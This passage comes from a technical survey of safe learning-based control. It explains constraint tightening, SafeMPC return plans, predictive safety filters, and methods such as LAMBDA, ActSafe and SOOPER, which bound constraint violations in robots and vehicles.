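This is *constraint tightening*, in which the planner works with a stricter limit than the real one to leave room for prediction error. Here the centre of the prediction must stay at least √(hᵀQh) short of the real limit.

The margin depends on how errors in different parts of the state are correlated. Suppose the cart's predicted position is uncertain by 0.1 m and its speed by 0.2 m/s, and the limit applies to the position plus half a second of travel, so that h = (1, 0.5). If the two errors are uncorrelated, the margin is 0.14 m. But a cart that is faster than predicted is usually also further along than predicted. A positive off-diagonal entry in Q represents this correlation, and a value of 0.015 increases the margin to 0.19 m. A value of −0.015 would reduce it to 0.07 m.

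For a Gaussian prediction with mean m and covariance S, the condition has the same form:

hᵀm + z √(hᵀSh) ≤ b

Here z is the margin in standard deviations, and z = 1.64 gives a 5 per cent risk of crossing the limit at that step. Boole's inequality bounds a run's risk by the sum of its steps' risks, so a planner can keep the risk over 100 steps to at most 5 per cent by allowing 0.05 per cent at each step, which raises z from 1.64 to 3.29. The margin only doubles when the permitted risk per step falls a hundredfold because a Gaussian has thin tails. With two limits at each step, splitting the risk evenly between them raises z only to 3.48.

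These small probabilities depend on the tails of the predicted distribution, where the approximations are least reliable. A learner that treats one constant error as 25 independent errors predicts a standard deviation that is one fifth of the true value. Its margin of 3.29 predicted standard deviations is then 0.66 true standard deviations, so the risk at that step is about 26 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent.

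Koller and colleagues criticize earlier planners with chance constraints for ignoring the approximation errors of multi-step predictions and for usually enforcing the constraints only over a finite horizon.

### Why the plan must end in a safe set

When the cart is moving at 2 m/s and the stop is 0.9 m away, a crash is already certain. A planner that looks only five steps ahead still finds an acceptable plan, because five steps of full braking move the cart only 0.8 m, even with the weakest plausible friction.

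The *terminal condition* prevents this by requiring the entire last predicted set to lie in the safe set. After five steps of worst-case braking, the cart is still moving at 1.2 m/s and needs another 1.2²/3.2 = 0.45 m to come to rest. The plan passes only if the stop is at least 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25 m away, which is the full worst-case stopping distance. The five-step plan is then as safe as one that predicts the motion all the way to a standstill, because the safe set covers the remaining steps.

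A smaller safe set makes the short horizon more restrictive. If the engineers can vouch for the backup controller only below 0.5 m/s, every plan must slow the cart to that speed within five steps. In the worst case, braking slows the cart by only 0.8 m/s in that time, so the learner must keep the cart at or below 1.3 m/s.

The 2018 version of SafeMPC required the backup controller to keep the system in the safe set once it had entered. Koller and colleagues acknowledged there that such a set and controller are hard to find for general systems. Their 2019 version lets the system leave the safe set under the backup controller, as long as it never breaks a constraint. For example, a car that enters the safe set in the middle of its lane may swing slightly outside the set before settling, provided it stays in the lane.

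### SafeMPC line by line

At each step, SafeMPC tries to solve the following problem, where R₀, R₁, …, R_T are the predicted ellipsoids and u₀, …, u_(T−1) are the planned actions with their feedback corrections:

minimise an objective J, subject to

- R₀ is the current state
- each Rᵢ₊₁ is the ellipsoid predicted from Rᵢ under uᵢ
- R₁, …, R_(T−1) lie within the state limits
- every action that uᵢ could produce from a state in Rᵢ lies within the action limits
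- R_T lies in the safe set

Any solution is a *return plan*, a sequence of actions predicted to bring the system back to the safe set without breaking a constraint.

1. Take as input the backup controller, the prior model and the statistical model of its error.
2. Fill the stored plan with T copies of the backup controller.
3. At each step, get an objective J for the task and try to solve the problem above.
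4. If the solver finds a return plan, store it in place of the old one.
5. If it finds none, delete the action just used from the front of the stored plan and add the backup controller at the end.
6. Apply the first action of the stored plan.
7. Update the statistical model with the measured result, and go back to line 3.

Suppose the stored plan is (u₀, u₁, u₂) and the learner has just applied u₀. If the solver fails three times in a row, the stored plan becomes (u₁, u₂, backup), then (u₂, backup, backup), then three copies of the backup controller. By then the system is in the safe set. As soon as the solver succeeds again, the learner resumes its task.

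The fallback in line 5 is necessary because a new return plan may not exist even though the old one is still good. Control engineers call a method *recursively feasible* if a solution at one step ensures a solution at the next. Koller and colleagues could not prove this property for SafeMPC. The old plan ends with an ellipsoid inside the safe set, but a new plan has to extend one step further, and there may be no action that keeps the next ellipsoid inside. The problem is also non-convex, so a solver can miss a solution that exists.

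### The safety theorem

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a system that starts in the safe set and follows this algorithm respects all its state and action limits at all times. The proof is by induction and assumes that all the model's error bounds hold, which happens with at least that probability.

The system starts in the safe set. If the solver finds no return plan, the backup controller acts, and by assumption it satisfies the constraints. If the solver finds a plan, the ellipsoids contain the true trajectory, so the system stays within its limits for T steps and ends in the safe set, where the backup controller can take over.

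Suppose the stored plan is safe at some step. At the next step, the solver may find a new return plan, which is safe for the reason just given. If it doesn't find one, the rest of the old plan still leads to the safe set. The learner has a safe plan either way, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

A failed search therefore reduces performance but not safety. Updating the model does not invalidate the stored plan either. The plan relies on an older model's error bounds, but these still hold after the update because the calibration assumption covers the bounds from every stage of learning jointly.

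The theorem needs the same assumptions as the ellipsoids, plus a backup controller that works on the real system. The algorithm also plans from an exactly known state, though Koller and colleagues suggest that with imperfect sensors the first ellipsoid could be a region that contains the true state. If the learner updates its model only at the end of an episode, the same bounds must hold at many more inputs. With two-step return plans and 50-step episodes, they must hold at 100 inputs for each model instead of two.

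### A separate plan for performance

A return plan is a poor way to judge how well an action serves the task. Its ellipsoids cover every plausible state but don't show how likely each state is, which is needed to calculate the action's expected cost. The plan is also usually too short. A racing driver can plan an emergency stop over a short distance, but has to think much further ahead to judge how steering before a bend affects the speed after it.

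Koller and colleagues therefore plan two trajectories at once. The return plan has T steps and uses the ellipsoids. The *performance plan* has H steps, usually more than T, and uses approximate Gaussian predictions to estimate the expected cost. The optimisation minimises this cost subject to all the constraints on the return plan and the requirement that both plans start with the same action. The plans may differ afterwards, because the learner normally plans again after one action. If it finds no new pair of plans, it follows the old return plan. The learner therefore keeps a way back even if an inaccurate performance plan wastes time.

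The performance plan can also encourage exploration. In the experiment below, the cost is approximately the squared distance to the goal when the cart is nearby, but levels off far away. When the cart is far from the goal, an uncertain prediction has a lower expected cost than a precise one because it includes some chance of ending up near the goal, while ending up even further away adds almost no cost.

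### The cart-pole test

Koller and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole while driving from position −2 to position 2.6. The rail ends at 3, so the cart has little room to overshoot, and the pole must not fall to the floor. The learner started with no data. Each run had eight episodes of 50 steps, with a model update after each episode. The group did six runs per setting, for a total of 48 episodes each.

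The comparison method used the performance plan with chance constraints at each predicted step, but had no return plan or fallback. SafeMPC used two-step return plans. The costs below are for the final episode and include only successful rollouts.

| Performance horizon | Failures without return plan | Failures with SafeMPC | Cost without return plan | Cost with SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 281.88 | over 1,000 |
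| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164.26 | 661.04 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153.16 | 163.42 |

The percentages for the comparison method correspond to 42, 5 and 9 crashes in 48 rollouts. Koller and colleagues attribute the crashes at horizon 5 to the planner's failure to account for the later effects of its actions on safety. At horizon 15, the crashes seemed to happen because the solver often found no acceptable plan and the method had nothing to fall back on. This would explain why a longer horizon did not simply make the method safer. SafeMPC's terminal condition addresses the first problem, and its stored return plan provides a fallback when the solver fails.

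At horizon 5, SafeMPC was safe but performed the task very badly. At horizon 15, its cost was only about 7 per cent higher than that of the comparison method, whose nine crashes do not count towards its cost.

Zero failures in 48 rollouts is encouraging but not conclusive. Even if the rollouts were independent, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The group also set β to 2, as in the 2018 experiments, and designed the backup controller from the true equations of the cart-pole, which a real learner would not have.

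In further runs, the learner found no reasonable strategy without a performance plan. With one, its cost fell fairly steadily over the episodes when return plans were one or two steps long, but fluctuated more when they were three or four steps long. Koller and colleagues suggest that longer return plans permit more aggressive manoeuvres, after which the learner more often has to switch to the return plan to recover.

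### Filtering the actions of any learner

SafeMPC handles the task and the return in one optimisation, so the task has to be a cost that the planner can predict. A *predictive safety filter* leaves the task to a separate learner and changes the learner's proposed action as little as needed for a return plan to exist. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and could equally supervise a student driver. At each step it solves the following problem:

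minimise ‖u − v₀‖, subject to v₀, v₁, …, v_(N−1) being a return plan

Here u is the proposed action and v₀ is the action the system carries out. If some return plan starts with u, the distance is zero and the system carries out u unchanged.

This filter does not compute ellipsoids. It predicts a single path with the mean model and tightens the limits according to a fixed schedule. If b = 1 for every limit, the limit at step i of the plan becomes 1 − εᵢ, with

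εᵢ = ε (1 + q + q² + … + qⁱ⁻¹) = ε (1 − qⁱ)/(1 − q)

Here ε is the margin after one step, and q, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step of feedback. If feedback halves every deviation (q = 1/2), the margin never exceeds 2ε. If feedback corrects deviations slowly, so that q is close to 1, the margin grows by almost ε per step.

A fixed schedule is valid only if the model's errors stay below a fixed size. The filter therefore constrains the plan to states and actions where the model's error bound is small enough. SafeMPC can plan through a poorly known region if the enlarged ellipsoids still fit within the limits, but the filter avoids such a region until more data have reduced the model's uncertainty there.

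The fallback also differs. When the filter finds no return plan of N steps, it searches for one of N − 1 steps at the next attempt, then N − 2, and so on, until the system is in the safe set. A shorter plan exists because the rest of the old plan, with feedback corrections, is one. Because the filter solves a new problem each time, it can still stay as close as possible to the learner's proposals on the way back.

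Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the system stays within its limits with a chosen probability if a return plan exists at the start, feedback can correct deviations from a planned path, and the model's error bound changes slowly enough from one state to the next. The theorem guarantees that a small enough permitted error size exists, but its exact value is hard to compute. For their simulations, they chose ε and q by testing systems sampled from the learned model.

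One simulation required a learner to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright without going more than 10 degrees past the top. The learner broke this limit repeatedly without the filter. When the filter used a model based on only ten measurements near the hanging position, the pendulum moved cautiously over 120 episodes, which produced 18,000 measurements. A filter with a model updated from these measurements then allowed the full swing. The simulation used q ≈ 0.9995, ε = 0.02 and 50-step plans. By the formula above, the margin at the last step is 0.99, which leaves only about 1 per cent of the original limit. A slightly larger ε would have left no room for any plan.

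Their other simulation was a quadrotor that learned to approach a landing position 0.2 m above the ground, with a minimum permitted height of 0.175 m. The safe set was any height above 1.5 m, and the data for the model came from flights at a safe altitude. The quadrotor touched the ground many times in 240 episodes without the filter, but respected its constraints in all 240 with it.

### When the nearest safe action is a poor one

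Koller and colleagues object that a filter doesn't take the task into account, so the safe action closest to the learner's proposal may be a bad choice. In their example, the state is an integer that starts at 0 and must never be negative, and each action adds −1, 0 or 1 to it. The cost to be minimized is −2 in state −1, −1 in state 1, and 0 everywhere else.

A planner that ignores the constraint proposes −1, to reach the state with cost −2. The filter replaces this with the nearest safe action, 0, which leaves the system where it is. The planner proposes −1 again at the next step, so the system stays at 0 forever with a cost of 0. The action 1 would have reached the best permitted state immediately, but it is further from −1 than 0 is. SafeMPC would choose 1, because it compares costs only among actions that leave a way back. In more realistic systems, Koller and colleagues expect that a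 learner separate from its filter might oscillate as it keeps pushing against the constraints.

The example depends on a planner that ignores the filter. A learner that observes the results of its proposals would notice that proposing −1 gives a cost of 0 while proposing 1 gives −1, and it would switch to proposing 1. Wabersich and Zeilinger speed this up by adding a penalty to the learning objective whenever the filter changes an action. In the quadrotor simulation the penalty was large, and the final policy flew the quadrotor to the landing position without intervention from the filter.

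*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves a formal version of this reply. It treats the system and the filter as a single environment without safety constraints. Standard learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees in this environment, and its best policy, run through the same filter, performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy for the original problem. In Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated test tasks, the filtered learners committed no violations during training, and their final scores matched or exceeded those of unfiltered learners.

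The theorem requires the filter to be permissive enough. A filter with a poor model or a very short horizon may block safe actions, and the best policy it allows can be worse than the best safe one. The theorem also concerns performance after learning has converged. It shows that a filter need not leave the system stuck, but a learner may still lose time discovering which of its proposals the filter will change.

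### Updating the model without losing the plan

When SafeMPC fails to find a new plan, it follows its old one. Another approach is to design the controller so that a new plan always exists, but learning makes this harder. An update can change the model's predictions, so a plan that was acceptable under the old model may violate a tightened limit under the new one.

Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019), in *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees*, update a Gaussian process while the controller runs. They add only measurements for which the model's prediction was inaccurate or uncertain, and limit the size of the dataset to keep the computation fast. The controller satisfies its constraints without a terminal set or a backup controller, and bounded model errors have only bounded effects on the output. However, the proof of these properties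 assumes a hard limit on the model's error instead of a probabilistic one. Before using each update, the controller must also check that the planning problem still has a solution.

Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, remove the need for this check. They also replace the ellipsoids, which can grow exponentially as linearisation errors accumulate. Before the system runs, a program computes a feedback controller and a measure of distance between states such that the controller shrinks the distance between any two trajectories at a known rate. The predicted set then consists of all states within a distance d of the planned path, and only d changes over time:

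rate of change of d = −(r − L) d + G w + E

Here r is the rate at which feedback shrinks deviations, and L accounts for how the unknown function changes away from the planned path. The error bound w is βσ on the planned path, G converts it into the chosen distance, and E covers bounded disturbances such as wind. If r is greater than L and the error bound stays constant, d settles at (Gw + E)/(r − L) rather than growing indefinitely. Tightening the constraints only requires moving each limit inwards by a fixed multiple of d.

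The controller keeps earlier GPs alongside the newest one so that old plans stay valid. Suppose the first model puts the cart's friction at a certain speed between 0.3 and 0.9 m/s², and a later one puts it between 0.4 and 1.0. The later model alone would allow a value of 0.95, which the earlier model had ruled out and the old plan did not cover. If both bounds are correct, the friction must lie between 0.4 and 0.9, so the controller uses this overlap, which never grows as new models arrive. The planner may also base its central prediction on any weighted sum of the old and new means, so it can always reproduce the old prediction and therefore the old plan.

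With these changes, Dubied and colleagues prove recursive feasibility. If a plan exists at the start, then with a chosen probability a plan exists at every later step, the constraints hold throughout, and the planned path converges to the target. Unlike the theorem for SafeMPC, this result also covers systems with bounded disturbances.

They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor flying in a vertical plane over a hill, where an unknown force from the air near the ground disturbed its flight. Predictions with the 2018 ellipsoids broke down after about one second, while the new predicted sets remained bounded. Learning during the flight brought the quadrotor to its target region 6 per cent sooner and reduced the tracking cost by 9 per cent, compared with a version that used only the 52 measurements collected beforehand.

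The method needs a suitable distance measure and feedback controller, which may not exist for a given system. The simulation took the range for the slope of the unknown force from the true function, which a real learner would not know, and Dubied and colleagues assumed β = 3 instead of deriving it. One solver iteration took 89 ms with learning and 51 ms without. The controller acted every 150 ms, so with learning there was time for only one iteration between actions, although the solver could use up to 50. The planner optimized only for reaching the target, so the quadrotor learned about the force near the ground only along the route it flew.

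## Training a policy on imagined trajectories with a limit on expected cost

The controllers described so far replan at every step. A learner can instead use its model between episodes, simulating many trajectories and adjusting a policy until the simulated results are good enough. It then runs the policy on the real system for a whole episode. Choosing an action takes little computation, and the learner no longer needs a new return plan at every step, but it has to judge in advance whether the whole episode will be acceptable.

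### Checking a policy before it runs

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, add such a check to PILCO, the policy-search method that predicts trajectories by moment matching. For each candidate policy, their algorithm predicts a Gaussian distribution for the state at every step, calculates the probability qₜ that the state is safe at step t, and multiplies the results:

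P = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

The learner runs a policy only if P is above a threshold, which was 0.9 in the experiments. It finds candidates by maximising R + ξP, where R is the predicted reward and ξ is the weight given to safety. If a candidate fails the check, the learner increases ξ and searches again. If one passes by a wide margin, the learner reduces ξ so that the task counts for more in the next search.

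Multiplying the per-step probabilities treats the steps as independent, so P may be too low if one wrong friction value causes all the risk. Moment matching can instead make P too high by making the predicted band too narrow, so P is an estimate rather than a bound.

The learner controlled one of two cars at a simulated junction, where the cars must not both be within about 10 m of the centre. In 48 runs of up to 15 trials each, it had 30 collisions in 526 trials, or 5.7 per cent. Without the check and with ξ fixed, there were 614 collisions in 720 trials for ξ = 1, 32 for ξ = 10 and 81 for ξ = 20. The best fixed weight, ξ = 10, had a slightly lower collision rate than the adaptive method, but finding it by trial would have caused many collisions. In one of the 48 runs, no candidate passed the check, so the learner made no trials.

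### The highest cost over all plausible models

P averages over everything the model does not know, so a dangerous but improbable law of motion has little effect on it. A stricter approach requires the policy to be acceptable under every plausible law of motion. The starting point is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximise J_r(π, f\*) subject to J_c(π, f\*) ≤ d

Here J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy π, f\* is the real dynamics and d is the limit. The learner does not know f\*. If its model is calibrated, though, f\* belongs to the set F of all functions that stay within βσ of the mean prediction. The pessimistic form of the constraint is

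max over f in F of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

If the highest cost over all plausible models is below the limit, so is the real expected cost.

Using the maximum predicted cost instead of the average can change whether the limit is satisfied. Suppose the rail ends 1.1 m away and each step past the end has a cost of 1. Of the five networks that predicted the cart's braking, one predicts a crash that leaves the cart past the end for 50 steps, and the other four predict no cost. The average cost of 10 is within a limit of 25, but the maximum of 50 exceeds it.

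Finding the maximum is easy with five networks, but the full set F contains infinitely many functions, each of which can have a different error at every state. The effect of an error also depends on where earlier errors have taken the system. Finding the worst function is therefore a hard optimisation problem, and the learner would have to solve it again for every policy it considers. Practical methods either take the highest cost over a few samples or add an uncertainty penalty to the cost of each step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that such heuristics sacrifice the original guarantees.

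### LAMBDA: five sampled world models

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) applies the pessimistic constraint to simulated robots that see only camera images. Its algorithm, LAMBDA, learns a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how these numbers will change. To represent epistemic uncertainty, LAMBDA fits a Gaussian to the network weights from recent stages of training and samples five sets of weights from this Gaussian. This takes less memory than training five separate networks.

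LAMBDA simulates 15 steps with each of five sampled models, and two networks called critics estimate the reward and cost that would follow. The algorithm uses the highest of the five cost estimates for the constraint and the highest of the five reward estimates for the objective, even if they come from different models. The optimistic reward estimate encourages the robot to try behaviour that might turn out well, while the pessimistic cost estimate discourages behaviour that could plausibly violate the constraint. As and colleagues conjecture that this combination lets the robot explore while being robust to model errors, but they do not prove it.

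The policy maximises reward minus a weighted cost, and LAMBDA updates the weight λ by

λ ← max(0, λ + μ (J_c − d))

where μ is a step size. The weight grows as long as the predicted cost exceeds the limit. This brings the cost down eventually, but the policy can break the limit in the meantime.

The test used six tasks from Safety Gym, in which robots drive or walk to goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. The cost limit was 25 per 1,000-step episode. After one or two million steps of training, LAMBDA's average costs ranged from 9.1 to 23.1, and it was the only method in the comparison to meet the limit on all six tasks. Averaging over the five models instead of taking the maximum gave policies that were less safe and earned less reward. In the box-pushing task, LAMBDA met the limit but failed to learn the task, because the box hid the goal from the camera. It succeeded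 when the box was partly transparent.

Costs were higher during training. They averaged 0.036 per step over the six tasks, or 36 per episode, and exceeded 25 per episode in five of them. LAMBDA therefore did not explore safely, although the policies it learned were safe, and As and colleagues name safety during learning as an open question.

### ActSafe: exploring first, then doing the task

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, took up that question. Their algorithm starts from a set of policies known to be safe and learns in two phases. In the first phase it ignores the task and runs the safe policy with the highest value of

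E[‖σ(s₀, a₀)‖ + ‖σ(s₁, a₁)‖ + …]

where σ(s, a) is the model's epistemic standard deviation for state s and action a. In other words, it looks for safe trajectories through the places it knows least about. In the second phase it maximises the reward among safe policies.

The first phase matters because the best policy may lie outside the set that the learner can certify at the start. A learner that only pursues reward may settle on the best policy within that set and never collect the data that would enlarge it. In the theory, ActSafe can add a new policy to the set if some policy already in it satisfies

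highest plausible cost + D ≤ d

where D limits how much the cost can change when the learner switches from the old policy to the new one. Suppose the limit is 25 and the highest plausible cost of the old policy is 15. Policies with D up to 10 then qualify. If more data reduce the highest plausible cost to 11, policies with D up to 14 qualify.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that after finitely many episodes the learner finds a policy within ε of the best one it could reach by expanding the starting set a given number of times. The proof assumes smooth dynamics that a Gaussian process (GP) can represent, Gaussian noise and an initial safe policy. The number of episodes required by the proof grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies this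 number by at least 64. The result shows that learning eventually finishes, but it isn't useful for predicting how long that takes.

The algorithms in the experiments differ from the one in the theorem. For tasks with a GP model, the program samples trajectories, takes the highest cost among them and penalises any excess over the limit. It draws a new random error at every step, so it tends to miss the extreme trajectories. Even so, the group reports that ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring two tasks, a pendulum with a speed limit and a cart-pole with a position limit, for ten episodes each. A version that planned with the mean prediction alone reached a higher reward but broke the constraints.

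For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of world models and replaces the cost c of each step with c + λ‖σ‖. The group tuned λ, so the guarantee does not apply here. The robots also collected initial data for 200,000 steps, 4 per cent of the five million training steps, without any safety requirement. After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the limit much less than LAMBDA on Safety Gym tasks and earned slightly less reward. In three tasks that give rewards only close to success, it did far better than a version that pursued reward from the start, and it broke the limit once.

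The constraint also helped exploration in one case, a cart-pole task. ActSafe learned enough in one million steps, while an explorer without a safety constraint needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that the unconstrained learner had a larger region to explore, much of it irrelevant to the task.

### A conservative policy as a starting point and fallback

During ActSafe's first phase, the system may perform its task very badly. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid a separate phase. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a *prior policy*, which is safe but cautious and comes from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action a in state s, SOOPER checks whether

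cost so far + Ĉ(s, a) < d

Ĉ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the system takes this action and then follows the prior policy. Both terms give later costs slightly less weight. If the inequality fails, the system uses the prior policy instead. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 8 so far, the system takes the learner's action if Ĉ is 12, but not if it is 18.

The prior policy plays a similar role to the backup controller in SafeMPC, but it only has to keep the expected cost low.

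To calculate Ĉ, SOOPER follows the mean prediction and adds a charge of λ‖σ‖ at each step. Wendl and colleagues prove that this gives an upper bound on the highest plausible cost if

λ = C × g/(1 − g) × (1 + √n) β / s

Here g is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later costs, n is the number of state variables, and s is the standard deviation of the system's noise. C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel. The learner no longer has to search for the worst model, but the amount added to each step's cost can be very large. With C = 1, g = 0.99, n = 4, β = 3 and s = 0.1, λ is about 8,900. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds 8.9 to the cost of a step, so the prior policy would have to take over often until the model is very accurate.

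SOOPER trains its policy on imagined trajectories that end wherever the prior policy would take over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there, which gives the learner an incentive to avoid handing over control whenever it can safely earn more. A bonus proportional to ‖σ‖ rewards exploration throughout, so the learner works on the task and enlarges its safe region at the same time.

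The safety theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. A second theorem shows that *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy, grows no faster than √N times a factor that depends on the information gain. If this factor grows slowly, the average loss per episode shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so running four times as many episodes roughly halves it. ActSafe's theorem, by contrast, limits the loss only after exploration has finished.

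In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies for five tasks with the wrong dynamics, then continued learning with the correct dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limits on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as every other method that did. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that acted 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the reward roughly doubled compared with the prior policy, and the measured average cost stayed within the limit throughout. These implementations use ensembles instead of GPs, so their safety depends on how well the networks' disagreement reflects the true error.

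### Separating randomness from ignorance

ActSafe and SOOPER reward epistemic uncertainty because data can reduce it. Rewarding all uncertainty would attract the learner to places that are simply random, and it would keep returning to them without learning anything. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, treat the two kinds separately in a planner called RAZER. It builds on PETS, which chooses actions by their average cost over the sampled trajectories. RAZER adds three terms to the predicted cost of an action sequence:

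- a penalty proportional to the aleatoric standard deviation at each step
- a bonus proportional to the epistemic standard deviation at each step
- a large penalty for each step at which the probability of a violation exceeds δ

RAZER measures epistemic uncertainty as the networks' disagreement along a shared mean path. The violation probability includes both kinds of uncertainty, because the source of an error doesn't affect whether the system crashes.

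In one test, a simulated agent had to cross lava on one of three bridges. The shortest bridge was exposed to random gusts of wind. PETS and RAZER planned with the same model, whose training data covered all three bridges. PETS succeeded in only 58 per cent of 50 runs because it sometimes planned a route over the windy bridge. RAZER succeeded in up to 96 per cent. When the aleatoric penalty was too large, the agent became so cautious that it moved slowly.

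RAZER also reduced violations in a test where a four-legged robot had to lean over a fragile object, but the robot moved less accurately. The planner in that test used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model. The result therefore supports the way RAZER uses uncertainty estimates but does not show that a learned model would produce good estimates.

Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024), in *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration*, argue that simply adding separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty leads to excessive risk-taking and unstable learning. They instead learn a distribution of total rewards whose parameters are themselves uncertain.

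### What a limit on the average allows

PETS crossed the windy bridge because a good average can hide a serious risk, and limits on expected cost have the same weakness. A limit of 1 allows both policy A, which incurs a cost of 1 in every episode, and policy B, which has a 1 per cent chance of incurring a cost of 100 and otherwise incurs none. If the cost represents wear on a gearbox, the total over many episodes may be all that matters, but B is much worse if a cost of 100 means a wrecked cart.

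Pessimism about the model does not solve this problem. The 1 per cent chance may be aleatoric and precisely known, in which case pessimism would not change the estimate. If the chance is uncertain and could be as high as 2 per cent, the highest plausible expected cost is 2. A limit of 1 then rules out B, but a limit of 2 still allows it, because the constraint applies to an average.

A limit d on expected cost partly restricts large violations. If costs cannot be negative, the probability of a cost of at least x is at most d/x. With a limit of 1, a cost of 100 or more has a probability of at most 1 per cent. With the Safety Gym limit of 25, the same probability could be as high as 25 per cent, so the limit gives little protection.

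Rare violations are also easy to miss in tests. LAMBDA's evaluations used 10 episodes, and policy B would incur no cost in 90 per cent of such evaluations. With the 50 episodes used for ActSafe, the figure is 61 per cent, and with the 128 used in most of SOOPER's experiments, it is 28 per cent.

One option is to limit a *tail-risk measure* instead of expected cost, such as the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) applies risk measures to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The table also includes a policy C, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of a cost of 1,000.

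| Policy | Average cost | Average of worst 5% | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 1% chance of 100 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| C: 0.1% chance of 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 100 |

Both tail measures distinguish A from B, but neither distinguishes B from C. For violations rarer than the chosen share of episodes, the tail measure is the ordinary average multiplied by a constant, so the original objection still applies to them. Choosing a smaller share helps but requires more simulation, because the worst 1 per cent of 1,000 imagined episodes is only ten episodes.

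*State augmentation* adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) uses this method and aims to keep almost every run within its budget. It works well against many small costs, since a robot that has used 24 of its 25 units can stop taking risks. It helps less with policy B, whose budget is untouched until the one step that costs 100. A penalty for exceeding the budget discourages that step during training, but if the chance of a violation is 1 per cent, only 1 per cent of the penalty counts towards the expected return. Banning every action that could exceed the budget would be stricter, but if the noise is Gaussian, every action may carry some tiny risk, in which case the ban would leave no action available.

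SOOPER also tracks the cost so far, but its check adds only an expected future cost to that total. With a limit of 1.5 and an accurate model, the check could still allow B's gamble. The prior policy would take over only after the violation.

Thomas and colleagues penalise states from which a violation is unavoidable. In their method, an imagined violation brings a reward of −C at every later step. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the discount factor is g, and every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps. With deterministic dynamics, entering such a state is never worthwhile if

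C > (r_max − r_min)/gᴴ − r_max

For the cart, H is 13. With rewards between 0 and 1 and g = 0.99, any C above 0.14 is enough. This answers the objection for deterministic systems with an accurate model, because no reward can then outweigh a violation that is certain to happen. In a random system, the expected penalty is proportional to the probability of a violation. A larger C rules out smaller risks, but for any finite C the learner will still accept a small enough risk in exchange for more reward. Wendl and colleagues leave open the problem of extending SOOPER to constraints on particular states that must hold with high probability.

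## Checking a plan against a finite set of sampled models

The pessimistic constraint depends on the highest cost over all plausible dynamics functions, but a planner cannot search infinitely many functions. It can instead draw a finite number M of complete dynamics functions from its model, roll out the plan or policy in each, and accept it only if a slightly tightened constraint holds in all M rollouts.

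For the cart, each draw is a whole curve of friction against speed, and a braking plan passes only if the cart stops in time on every curve. The real friction curve will not be among the draws, so the planner also needs a margin. Suppose one of the drawn curves lies within 0.05 m/s² of the real one at every speed. To stop from 2 m/s, the real cart then needs at most 4 cm more than the cart in that draw. Nobody knows which draw it is, so the planner keeps 4 cm free in all of them. The next step is to work out how many draws it takes to get one that close.

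### Why the draws must be whole functions

A rollout through one sampled curve makes nearly the same error at neighbouring speeds, so its errors don't cancel the way independent errors would, or make the abrupt changes that the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues allow.

Hewing and colleagues sample step by step and treat each drawn value as a new measurement, which keeps a function consistent along a single trajectory. A planner revises its plan many times, so a drawn function must also stay consistent across every version of the plan. Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, therefore keep the values already drawn for each function while the optimiser adjusts the plan. Once the optimiser settles, the predicted trajectories are exactly those that M fixed functions would produce. The method discards any function that leaves the Gaussian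 process (GP) model's error bounds.

A comparison on a simulated pendulum tested three kinds of prediction over 31 steps, with 200,000 sampled functions as the reference. Tangent-based propagation gave a range that was far too narrow, while the 2018 ellipsoids gave one that was far too wide. Using just 20 sampled functions gave a range close to the reference. However, sampled trajectories always lie inside the full range, so they miss some of its edge. The 2024 analysis proved only that this gap closes as the number of samples goes to infinity, so it gives no guarantee for a planner that uses 20 samples.

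### What the scenario approach guarantees

Control engineers already had a theory for finite samples. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, draw M independent cases of whatever is uncertain, find the best design that satisfies the constraint in all of them, and bound the share of all other cases in which that design fails. If the problem is convex and has k decision variables, it is enough that

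M ≥ (2/α) (ln(1/δ) + k)

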